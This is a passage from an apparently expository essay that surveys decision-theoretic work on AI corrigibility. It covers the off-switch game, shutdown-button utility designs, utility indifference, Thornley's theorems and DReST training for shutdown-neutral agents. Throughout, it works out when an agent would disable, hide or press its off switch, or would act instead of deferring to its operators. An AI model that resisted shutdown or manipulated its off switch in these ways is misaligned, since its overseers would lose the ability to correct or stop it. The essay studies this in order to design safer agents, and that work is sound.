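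Suppose an agent with near-absolute power would have a 99% chance of getting its favorite outcome (utility 1) and a 1% chance of getting its worst (utility 0). If it currently expects a utility of 0.6, it will accept up to a 39% risk of its worst outcome to get that power. If it already expects 0.98, it will accept only about a 1% risk. Tarsney makes the same two exceptions in general terms, writing that near-absolute power will tempt most maximizers unless their prospects without it are already very good or the costs of seeking it are very high.

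Here "sufficiently powerful" means having a good chance at near-absolute power. If future AI systems live among many competing agents, as people do now, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what they will do.

### Gallow on random desires

Gallow also assumes that we know nothing about what a superintelligence wants, but reaches a more skeptical conclusion. Sia, the superintelligence in his milk example, assigns a degree of desire to each way the world might turn out. Our expectation of that degree is the same for every possible world, and we think her actual desire is as likely to be above it as below it by any given amount. We also learn nothing about her desire for one world from her desire for another.

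The main difference from Tarsney's example is that Gallow counts the action as part of the outcome, arguing that a real agent might care which action it took. For example, a Sia who wants to calculate digits of pi might dislike interrupting her calculations to fight humanity for resources. Once the action is included, no outcome of staying on is the same as any outcome of shutting down. Exact ties then have probability zero, so we no longer need a coin.

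But the guarantee that extra options can't hurt also fails, because the agent can no longer stay on and get the same outcome that shutdown would have brought. Gallow proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. If the acts are accepting shutdown and resisting it, her chance of resisting is 50%.

With more than two acts, random desires produce some biases. If Sia's desires also follow a normal distribution, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. This is because averaging over many possible worlds pulls an act's expected utility toward the middle, while an act with one certain result is more likely to come out very good or very bad. In Gallow's example with three acts, their chances of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that each of *n* acts has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which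 is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four, so none can be ruled out.

The bias toward keeping options open appears when Sia makes a series of choices. For example, each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be her favorite, there is a 90% chance that she waits on the first day. Gallow accepts this bias, which becomes very strong with enough prizes.

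He finds a similar bias toward keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that she will choose *a*. If she cares only about which she ends up with, she has a reason to keep her desires if she prefers *b* and is indifferent if she prefers *a*. If she may also care about the change itself, she has three results to compare: *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, and *a* with new ones. Two of the three involve keeping her desires, so if each is equally likely to be the best, she keeps them two times out of three, even when no results are tied.

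However, a bias toward having more choices can make an agent more likely to risk death. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play.

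That is a strange prediction about any agent with an ordinary goal. It follows because Gallow treats Sia's desire to survive three rounds as independent of her desire to survive two. A system that wanted digits of pi would want to survive two rounds and three rounds for the same reason, and would see each round as a one-in-six chance of losing all its future digits. The example is a good objection to deriving self-preservation from randomness alone, but it is weaker evidence about systems with a single goal that takes time to achieve.

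Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If he were asked to pick a number between one and a billion, he would be more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. Tarsney, by contrast, argues that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about, so safety doesn't depend on whether the true figure is slightly above or below one-half. He would most like to know how often an agent would seek power when it has little chance of success and much to lose by failing, and that requires real information about its goals.

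### Thorstad on counting and disempowerment

Thorstad has two objections to counting reward functions and a third to what Turner and colleagues infer from their result. The first is that the count changes if we model the off state differently. He imagines replacing it with "Dreamland", a large network of states where an agent does harmless things like counting sheep and can move around freely but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same kind of theorem shows that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. In the example with a single reward, the count would be 100 to four in favor of a 100-state Dreamland over the two rooms.

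Turner and colleagues could accept this, but then the danger would be easy to fix, since we could offer AI systems a Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all those states as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad sympathizes with that reply but points out that accepting it means giving up the counting argument. If 100 similar states are worth no more to an agent than one, we can't infer much from the number of states outside shutdown either.

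I find this convincing as an objection to the count, but it gives no reason to worry less about any particular maximizer. An agent that wants to win chess games gets no wins from counting sheep, so it will stay out of Dreamland no matter how large we make it.

Thorstad also objects that counting the ways to rearrange an agent's values doesn't show how the agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped those numbers, he would rob her, and if we added blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements would favor a crime. But his upbringing and capacity to learn made those other values unlikely, so it doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be a criminal. He expects even far from perfect training to do something similar for a superintelligent system.

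Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. (In later work on "retargetable" agents, Turner examines how easily a change in training could redirect a system's choices.) The disagreement is therefore about what training produces, which neither this theorem nor the one about taking resources settles.

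Thorstad's third objection is that preserving options is not the same as disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Thorstad replies that they give little argument for this step. In their sense, an agent seeks power if it puts itself in a better position to achieve a range of goals, and it might do that to help people or save the whales. Even if it values its options, it need not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. He also cites Gallow's suggestion that getting rid of humans could reduce an agent's options, because a world with other agents may offer more choices.

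Tarsney agrees that one agent can have power without reducing another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each is so meek that they would go along with any other suggestion. Each can get any pizza with certainty, so in his sense they all have absolute power over the order at the same time.

But he thinks that when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's power must come at least partly at the others' expense. Shutdown is a clear case. If an operator wants the system off and the system does better by staying on, they can't both have the final say. An agent that secures its options by disabling the off switch takes that one power away from the operator. Whether it would gain by taking other powers depends on what else people could do to it and on what it wants.

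## The off-switch game

A robot has no reason to contest its operator's final say if its goal is to satisfy the operator's preferences and the operator knows those preferences better than it does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small model of this situation. The robot in the model follows the argmax rule as strictly as Omohundro's chess robot does, but the rule gives it a reason to leave its off switch alone.

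### The value of waiting

The robot's only goal is to maximize one human's utility. It is considering an action but doesn't know how much utility, *U*, the action would bring her. Switching off counts as 0. The robot has three options. It can act at once and bring her *U*, disabling the switch or otherwise getting around her. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell her what it proposes and wait for her to either switch it off or let it go ahead.

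The human knows *U*. If she is rational, she lets the robot go ahead when *U* is positive and switches it off when *U* is negative, so waiting brings whichever of *U* and 0 is higher. Without her, the robot would have to choose according to its average estimate. The margin of waiting over the better of the other two options is therefore

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],\,0)$$

This is never negative. Since max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, its average is at least as large as both *E*[*U*] and 0. The margin is strictly positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad.

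Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting has an expected utility 4 higher than acting, because the action has a 40% chance of being bad, in which case the human prevents a loss of 10 by stopping it.

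Even a little doubt about what a person wants can be enough to make the robot ask first. Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) adapts an example from Stuart Russell, who helped create the game. A robot assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would want the room. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40, and asking first has 40.5. A maximizer asks because of that 0.5 difference, and it would ask even if the difference were a billionth. The indifference to the size of a gain that harmed us in the sunlight example helps us here.

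### Humans who make mistakes

The argument works only if the human's decision depends on *U*. If lightning might hit the off switch, the robot learns nothing about its plan by waiting for the storm to pass. It will either act or be switched off at random, and a random mixture of two options can't be better than the better one.

Real people fall somewhere between perfect rationality and lightning. Suppose that the human in the example makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

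$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10\,e = 6 - 10e$$

Acting is worth 2, so waiting is better only while *e* is below 0.4. At 0.4 the two tie, and above it the robot disables the switch. The threshold equals the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, so the robot defers only to people who are less likely to be mistaken than it is. The same rule holds whenever the possible gain and loss are the same size. A robot that thinks its action is good with probability *p*, where *p* is more than one-half, will wait only if *e* is below 1 − *p*.

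Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic kind of error, in which the human mostly goes wrong when little is at stake. They assume that the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and they show that

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here π(*U*) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, π′ is how fast that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit the robot gets because her decisions follow *U*, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

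Sometimes we would want the robot to disable the switch. In the original paper's example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler "a big red off switch."

### When the robot is sure

Now suppose that the robot is certain that *U* is +10. A rational human will approve, so waiting and acting are both worth 10. A robot that broke this tie by tossing a coin would disable its switch half the time. If the delay from waiting reduces the payoff by 0.01, or if the human has a one-in-a-million chance of refusing by mistake, acting at once becomes the best option. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds, using a different model of human error, that a robot with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to an imperfect human.

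All these calculations assume that disabling the switch takes no effort. If the effort reduced utility by 0.1, even a robot that was certain would accept a delay that reduced it by 0.01. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention such effort as a complication for later work. It would matter most when the robot is nearly certain, because the difference in expected utility between disabling the switch and leaving it alone is then tiny.

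If an action has a 99.9% chance of yielding +10 and otherwise yields −10, consulting a perfectly rational human raises the robot's expected utility by only 0.01. The robot won't consult her if asking reduces utility by more than that. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, imagines a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up each mug or touches a couch cushion. (The off-switch game belongs to a wider framework called CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to maximize a human's utility while learning her preferences from her behavior. A "corrigible" machine lets people correct it or switch it off.) Nobody would want such an assistant, and an optimal robot would skip most of the questions. The post suggests that this might be safe enough if the robot still shut down when told to.

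But the same post shows that the robot might not shut off when told to if the game lasts more than one round. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth +1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut off. In a one-round game it would. With 99 rounds left, it does better to do nothing this round and propose the other action in the next. This is easy to fix, if someone notices the problem, by giving the human a third answer, "wait". An order to shut off then means that she has no better use for the robot.

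Rivals can also give a robot a reason not to wait. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether corrigibility survives when several AI systems interact. If each system expects the other may act before consulting anyone, both may lose by waiting. In the first example, an expected loss of more than 4 from waiting would make the robot act.

A robot that is very good at working out what people want has less reason to keep its off switch than one that is bad at it. Designers could try to keep the robot unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful. The robot produces the most value when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants, and extra uncertainty reduces that value more steeply when it has many actions to choose from.

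### Carey's sign error

A robot can also be uncertain about the wrong things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, drops the assumption that the robot has a correct model of what the human might want. In the main example, the robot can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route whose value depends on θ, a fact about the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the robot's reward function.

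| | Safe route | Risky route, in fact | Risky route, as the faulty robot sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| θ = 1 | 1 | −50 | 54 |

The faulty robot doesn't know θ and listens to the human to find out. But it thinks the risky route is better for either value, so nothing she says can change its choice. With probability 0.05 the function is faulty and θ is 1, and she loses 50. This lowers her expected utility by 2.5, and no other case brings her more than 2, so she expects to lose overall whatever she tells the robot. An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help her, because the faulty robot sees shutting down as giving up 2 or 54.

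If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can always recommend the safe route and shut the robot down if it goes the other way. This strategy is worth 0.9 to her, but it works only until the robot finds a path on which she can't reach the switch. Carey also tries compensating the robot for shutting down, but the argmax argument applies even to this robot, which was designed to defer. If it is faulty, it still avoids the switch for a trivial gain, perhaps from putting the switch's hardware to another use.

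*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), which Smitha Milli wrote with three of the off-switch game's creators, had already examined robots with faulty models of what people want. It found that a robot whose model leaves out something people care about obeys less than it should, while one whose model includes irrelevant extras obeys more. The paper recommended that designers err on the side of obedience for now. It also proposed that a robot follow orders for a trial period, test whether its model predicts them, and keep obeying permanently if it doesn't.

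Carey replies that a different bug could defeat the check. A robot might classify a good action and a bad one as the same action, predict every order correctly and then perform the bad one forever. Carey would rather have a small shutdown module that works even if the rest of the program is wrong. The two sides may not disagree much. In a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a contributor to the post says that, as far as they know, the researchers who devised the game never believed that CIRL solved the problem under Carey's assumptions.

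### Neth's misleading signals

Carey's robot has a bug, but Neth argues that a robot without one might not defer either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Neth credits this theorem to the statistician I. J. Good. It assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

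Neth questions both assumptions. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could mislead them, and designers might want such a cautious agent. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable, and a sensible machine would allow for faults in its own updating. If there is any chance of such a fault, however small, the machine should turn down free information in some situations. Neth doesn't estimate how often a real machine would face those situations.

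The third assumption is more important here, because dropping it leaves the argmax rule in place. Suppose that Alice's answer misleads Rob with probability ε, because the line is bad, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. When Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, asking is worth

$$0.9 \times 45\,(1-\varepsilon) - 0.1 \times 5\,\varepsilon = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon$$

and booking without asking is still worth 40. Rob stops asking once ε is above about 1.2%. The more confident Rob is to begin with, the smaller the error rate that has this effect.

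Neth reconciles this with Good's theorem, whose conditions Rob meets, by distinguishing learning from deferring. A robot that defers has to do what Alice says, while one that only learns her answer can still choose what to do. The theorem gives Rob a reason to learn her answer but not to defer to it. If ε is 2% and Alice says no, there is still about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. Rob would gain 45 on average if she did and lose only 5 if she didn't, so it books the room anyway.

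That may be harmless in the case of a hotel. Neth's more serious example, also from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob is confident enough that people would accept this, it won't ask. The game was supposed to save designers from having to write down human preferences correctly, but they still have to get Rob's initial beliefs about those preferences right, which is presumably just as hard.

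Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic about the cases that matter most. He argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to shut down is a credible sign that carrying on could be catastrophic, especially if people can show how worried they are. The arithmetic partly supports him. If Alice stood to lose 500 on average from an unwanted booking, instead of 5, Rob would keep asking her as long as her answers misled it less than about 45% of the time. When the possible harm is large, a robot will defer despite much more human error, provided that its beliefs include that harm. Carey's faulty robot did not meet this condition, because it counted the disaster as a gain of 54.

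### Russell's reply on learning everything

"The Off-Switch Game" notes another limitation, that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn *U* and then decide. In the first example, waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. If the robot could learn *U* for itself with a loss of 0.2, disabling the switch first would be worth 5.8.

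Yudkowsky and others at MIRI turned this into a general objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. The AI is uncertain only about the color, so once it has asked humans which one they prefer, it has no further reason to consult them.

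Russell replied, in comments that Astral Codex Ten quotes, that any doubt about the human's decision is enough to make the robot wait, and that a robot with no such doubt has no preference either way. Continuing to observe people is itself an action, and they might object to it. The claim about doubt follows from the theorem if the human never makes mistakes, but not in the example with the 10% error rate. Russell also said that an AI could become certain of a goal as bad as making paperclips only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. If they had ruled out the true goal but left in one that was 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they wanted.

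Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. The AI can predict when it will reach that point and will protect itself until then. He expects any learning rule that people currently know how to state to end up far from human values. The post concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI could acquire a wrong model of human preferences that nothing would correct. Carey's sign error is a small example of such a model, so this can happen. Neither man could show how likely it is in a system built with more care.

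### What the robot knows and the human doesn't

Even a flawless robot may have reason to bypass a perfectly rational human if it knows something she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has obtained some code to delete files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

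| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair do better, with a value of 1.75, if the assistant runs the older code without asking, since that can't do much harm, and asks only about the newer code.

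If the assistant could tell her which code it had, leaving the decision to her would be worth 2, the best result. Garber and colleagues prove that the human can always make the decision when the AI can pass on everything it has observed. But they also find cases in which adding a limited communication channel makes the AI defer less often, and others in which giving the human more information does. An AI that has read millions of documents can't pass on everything, so this problem is likely to grow with the difference in knowledge between the AI and the human.

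### Wanting what the human wants

All these robots except the faulty ones try to maximize a human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building an AI with that aim is a difficult open problem. Clark accepts that the game is an exception to his argument about the veto, but conjectures that AI systems will normally treat their goals as settled.

The chess robot's utility function counts only wins. When its owner reaches for the plug, the robot learns something about what the owner wants, but this gives it no reason to stop unless the owner knows something about chess that the robot doesn't.

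## The shutdown button

Designers who can't build a robot that wants what its operator wants could try giving it a goal that changes when someone presses a button. The chess robot would try to win games until someone pressed the button, and then it would care only about shutting down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) found in *Corrigibility* that a maximizer with such a goal would often interfere with the button, and that the obvious repair would leave it with no reason to keep the button working.

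### Two goals joined by a button

The model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent follows the argmax rule both times. If the programmers don't press the button, its utility function is $U_N$, their first attempt at writing down what they want. If they do press it, the utility function is $U_S$, which rewards shutting down.

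Soares and colleagues want the agent to shut down when the button is pressed and to have no motive to prevent or cause the press. Any machines or successors it builds should also obey the button. Otherwise, the agent should maximize $U_N$.

The scale of $U_S$ is arbitrary on its own. But once the designers combine the two utility functions, the agent can compare a future with a button press to one without, and the value $U_S$ assigns to shutting down strongly affects which future it prefers.

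Suppose, for illustration, that staying on is worth 1, shutting down is worth *s*, and there is a 1% chance that somebody presses the button. By hiding the button, the agent can cut that chance to 0.1%, at a cost *c* that it pays whether or not a press follows. The margin of hiding the button over leaving it alone is

$$0.009\,(1-s) - c$$

If shutting down has zero utility, the agent will accept any loss of utility below 0.009 to avoid it. The agent could also press the button itself, which would raise the chance of shutdown from 1% to 100%.

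| Utility of shutting down | Most it would pay to hide the button | Most it would pay to press the button |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | Nothing |
| 0.99 | 0.00009 | Nothing |
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1.01 | Nothing | 0.0099 |
| 2 | Nothing | 0.99 |

Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent will give something up to prevent a press if the utility of shutting down is too low, and to cause one if it is too high. Setting it too high may be the more dangerous mistake, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do something harmful on purpose so that the programmers press it. In the example, setting *s* too high by 0.01 also gives the agent a motive 110 times as strong as setting it too low by 0.01, because a 1% chance can rise much further than it can fall.

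Only a perfect match removes both motives, but a close match may be enough if interfering would itself lose the agent enough utility. At 0.99, the agent leaves the button alone as long as the act of hiding it loses more than 0.00009. Soares and colleagues note that the match has to be closer when manipulation loses less utility. "Sufficiently powerful" here means able to influence whether the button is pressed while losing little utility.

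### Engineering a tie

Even if the values of staying on and being shut down are exactly equal today, they won't stay equal. Suppose the agent acquires a server that raises the value of staying on from 1 to 1.0006. Staying on is now worth more than being shut down, so the agent will give up as much as 0.0000054 in utility to hide the button. If the value of staying on had fallen by the same amount, the agent would have had a motive to press the button.

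Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong developed, replaces the fixed number with a correction that follows the agent's prospects. In the version that Soares and colleagues study, an agent that has taken first action $a_1$ gets $U_N$ if there is no press and $U_S + f(a_1)$ if there is one, where

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

The first term adds the utility the agent would expect without the press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is then the same with or without a press, whatever it does first. The correction doesn't depend on the agent's final action, so after a press it still picks the action that scores highest under $U_S$, which is to shut down.

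The agent therefore won't accept any loss in $U_N$, however small, just to change the chance that the button is pressed. Here the argmax rule helps the designers, because the agent won't hide the button if doing so lowers $U_N$ by even a billionth.

But the agent won't give up even a billionth of a unit of utility to keep the button working, either. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that leaving out the code that stops the machines after a press would save time worth 0.000001, and that $U_S$ rates runaway machines at −1,000,000. The agent leaves out the code because the correction term rises by slightly more than a million, which puts the agent ahead by 0.000001 even if somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do the same for any gain, however small, and any loss under $U_S$, however large.

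The button is no safer than the code. If disconnecting it would save a watt of power that the agent could use, the agent disconnects it. If disconnecting it would make no difference to $U_N$, the two options tie exactly, and a tie-breaking rule determines whether the agent leaves the button connected.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets a higher standard: the AI must also want to preserve the switch and its behavior, even if it can modify itself. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer meant to give arbitrarily advanced maximizers this motive. Holtman proves that the agents have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer in a large set of "non-hostile" universes. In a hostile universe, other forces may be strong enough to break the layer.

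Utility indifference also gives the agent a reason to have the button pressed after bad luck. Because the correction makes a press exactly as good as no press, the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. But the agent could first build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of $U_N$ given no press would be 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on how the coin lands.

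With such an arm, the agent would turn down a guaranteed payoff of 5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10, since it could have the button pressed whenever the gamble failed. An agent without access to its own button might commit itself to doing damage after a bad outcome, so that people would press the button. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might fix this. They think it is harder to fix the agent's lack of any motive to maintain the button, because the compensation that causes it is central to the technique.

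### Thornley's first two theorems

An agent doesn't have to be an expected-utility maximizer to interfere with its shutdown button. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) derives similar behavior from weaker assumptions. The paper is about powerful agents, meaning those that can interfere with people's ability to shut them down. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero isn't one of them, since it has no information about the possibility of shutdown and no way to affect it.

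In Thornley's setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These actions affect only the probability of a press. They don't change what the agent can expect after a press or without one. Thornley calls each of those prospects a lottery, because its outcome may be uncertain, and makes six assumptions about the agent:

- **Option Set Independence:** its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
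- **Backward Induction:** it predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and takes this into account now.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** it is indifferent between two histories that differ only in whether it tried to prevent a press, tried to cause one or did neither.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** moving probability between prospects that it regards as equally good makes no difference to it.
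- **Transitivity:** if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- **Better Chances:** it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a larger chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a smaller one.

According to the First Theorem, an agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers an unpressed lottery to the corresponding pressed one, and will reliably try to cause the press if it prefers the pressed lottery. The agent doesn't care about manipulation as such, so its three actions differ only in how likely they are to lead to the lottery it prefers. Under Better Chances, it chooses the action with the highest chance of doing so.

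This doesn't depend on how strong the preference is or how much the agent can change the odds. The theorem therefore extends the argument about tiny gains to many agents without a utility function. But it keeps something close to the argmax rule, because Thornley assumes that the agent never takes an action if it strictly prefers another. Interfering also requires no sacrifice in this setting, so even a very weak preference is enough to make the agent interfere.

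An agent could avoid the First Theorem's conclusion by having no preference about whether the button is pressed. Thornley's Second Theorem shows that this is hard for a useful agent with complete preferences, which can lack a preference only by being indifferent. Suppose an agent discovers facts for us in runs that are short or long and yield between zero and five facts. Among runs of the same length, it prefers those that yield more facts.

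If the agent is indifferent between a short run with four facts and a long run with three, it must prefer that short run to a long run with two facts, and prefer a long run with four facts to that short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run, at most six are ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30. Real agents will be less tidy, but one that distinguishes finely between better and worse results will usually care how long it runs.

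### What the agent will pay

Interfering with the shutdown button normally uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal. Thornley's Third Theorem shows that this doesn't reliably prevent interference. An agent willing to give up something now for something better later will also, in some cases, give up something now to prevent or cause a later press of the button.

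Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down after the first step and staying on for a second step that yields nothing. It will then give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid being shut down before a second step where it can discover 101. A perfectly patient agent, which doesn't discount the future, would give up 100.

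Designers could make the agent less patient, but an agent that always pursued the best result at the next step would be nearly useless. Each increase in patience makes the agent more useful, but also makes it willing to give up more to control the button. Thornley thinks impatience is promising, provided that people can ensure that the agent would actually have to give up more to interfere with the button than it is willing to.

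That depends heavily on when the agent is choosing. Suppose a perfectly patient agent expects 1,000 more facts if it stays on and none if it shuts down. If the chance of a press is 1%, cutting it to 0.1% is worth nine facts, the same proportion as the 0.009 in the earlier example. If the operators have decided to press the button and the agent can still cut their chance of succeeding to 10%, interfering is worth 900 facts. If the agent had to give up 50 facts to break a lock on the button, the lock would deter it in the first case but not in the second, when the operators need the button to work.

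### Gaps instead of ties

Thornley's own remedy gives up completeness. The agent would have preferential gaps, like the one between chess wins and checkers wins in the earlier example. If an agent is indifferent between two options, a sweetener (a small improvement to one of them) makes it prefer the improved option, whereas an agent with a preferential gap can still lack a preference.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have gaps of this kind between runs of different lengths. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions. The fact-finding agent would keep all 30 of its preferences between runs of the same length, 15 among the short runs and 15 among the long ones. It would have no preference in any of the 36 mixed pairs, so no extra fact could make it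 prefer a longer run to a shorter one.

An agent with only this gap might still interfere with the button, since it prefers neither a short run nor a long one and might choose either. Thornley therefore proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a property called Neutrality+. An agent with this property maximizes expected utility but ignores how probable each run length is.

Suppose hiding the button would make the fact-finding agent find one fewer fact, however long the run. An ordinary maximizer with 1,000 facts still to find would hide it, since a lower chance of a press is worth nine facts. The agent with Neutrality+ ignores the lower chance. It expects one fewer fact whether the run is short or long, so it does not hide the button.

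| Effect of hiding the button on the facts found, at every length | Ordinary maximizer | Utility indifference | Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fewer | Hides it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| None | Hides it | Either | Either |
| One more | Hides it | Hides it | Hides it |

The last row is a problem for both remedies. If disconnecting the button frees some memory and yields one more fact at every run length, even an agent that doesn't care how long it runs will disconnect it. Designers would have to make sure that interfering with the button never brings such a gain.

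Neutrality+ should still do better than utility indifference on the building site. Under utility indifference, the correction term fully compensates the agent for anything that goes wrong after the button is pressed. An agent with Neutrality+ still cares about what happens in short runs, so if it ranks runaway machines below stopped ones, it has a reason to write the code that stops them. It might also build successors that do care how long they run. But it would not accept any loss to hide this from people just to avoid an early shutdown, so such projects should be easier to notice.

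### Training neutral agents

A reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories) trains such agents by penalizing them for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. In a typical test, the agent collects coins on a small grid, and stepping on a certain square makes the game last longer. After several long games, the coins in another long game bring less reward. The agent does best by varying the length at random and collecting as many coins as it can in whatever time it has.

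Researchers score the result on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. Usefulness is the agent's coin total divided by the most it could have collected in a game of the same length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

Thornley and four colleagues reported in 2025 that simple agents could learn to be both neutral and useful in such grids. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley also worked on, extended the method to deep reinforcement learning agents and a language model, and tested both in situations they had not met in training. DReST agents trained with PPO and A2C, two standard learning algorithms, scored 11% and 18% higher on Usefulness, respectively, than the baseline agents. The language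 model scored the maximum for Usefulness and nearly the maximum for Neutrality.

Cullen and colleagues call this early evidence, and the scores are only indirect evidence about shutdown resistance. A neutral agent that can lengthen its game without giving anything up will do so about half the time. The theory predicts that it would give up nothing to stop its operators from switching it off, but these results don't show that.

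Thorstad argues that the method also has a high "safety tax", meaning that the agent gives up performance for safety, and that the Usefulness score does not show this. Suppose a game lasts two steps and offers one coin, but the agent can press a button to add three steps and collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets two coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5 coins. Both have perfect Usefulness, because the score compares each game only with others of the same length.

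If the longer game offered 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5, and Thorstad points out that the number of lost coins has no upper limit. The loss can't exceed half the total when there are two lengths, but it could approach nine-tenths with ten equally likely lengths. He compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. The neutral agent similarly treats the length of its run as something it doesn't influence.

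Cullen and colleagues recognize that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. The loss also comes from the property meant to make the agent safe. An agent that lengthened its run whenever this brought more coins would have the same reason as any other maximizer to hide its button.

### Obedience first

Another approach keeps complete preferences but gives obedience lexical priority over every other goal. The other goals then count only when the options tie on obedience.

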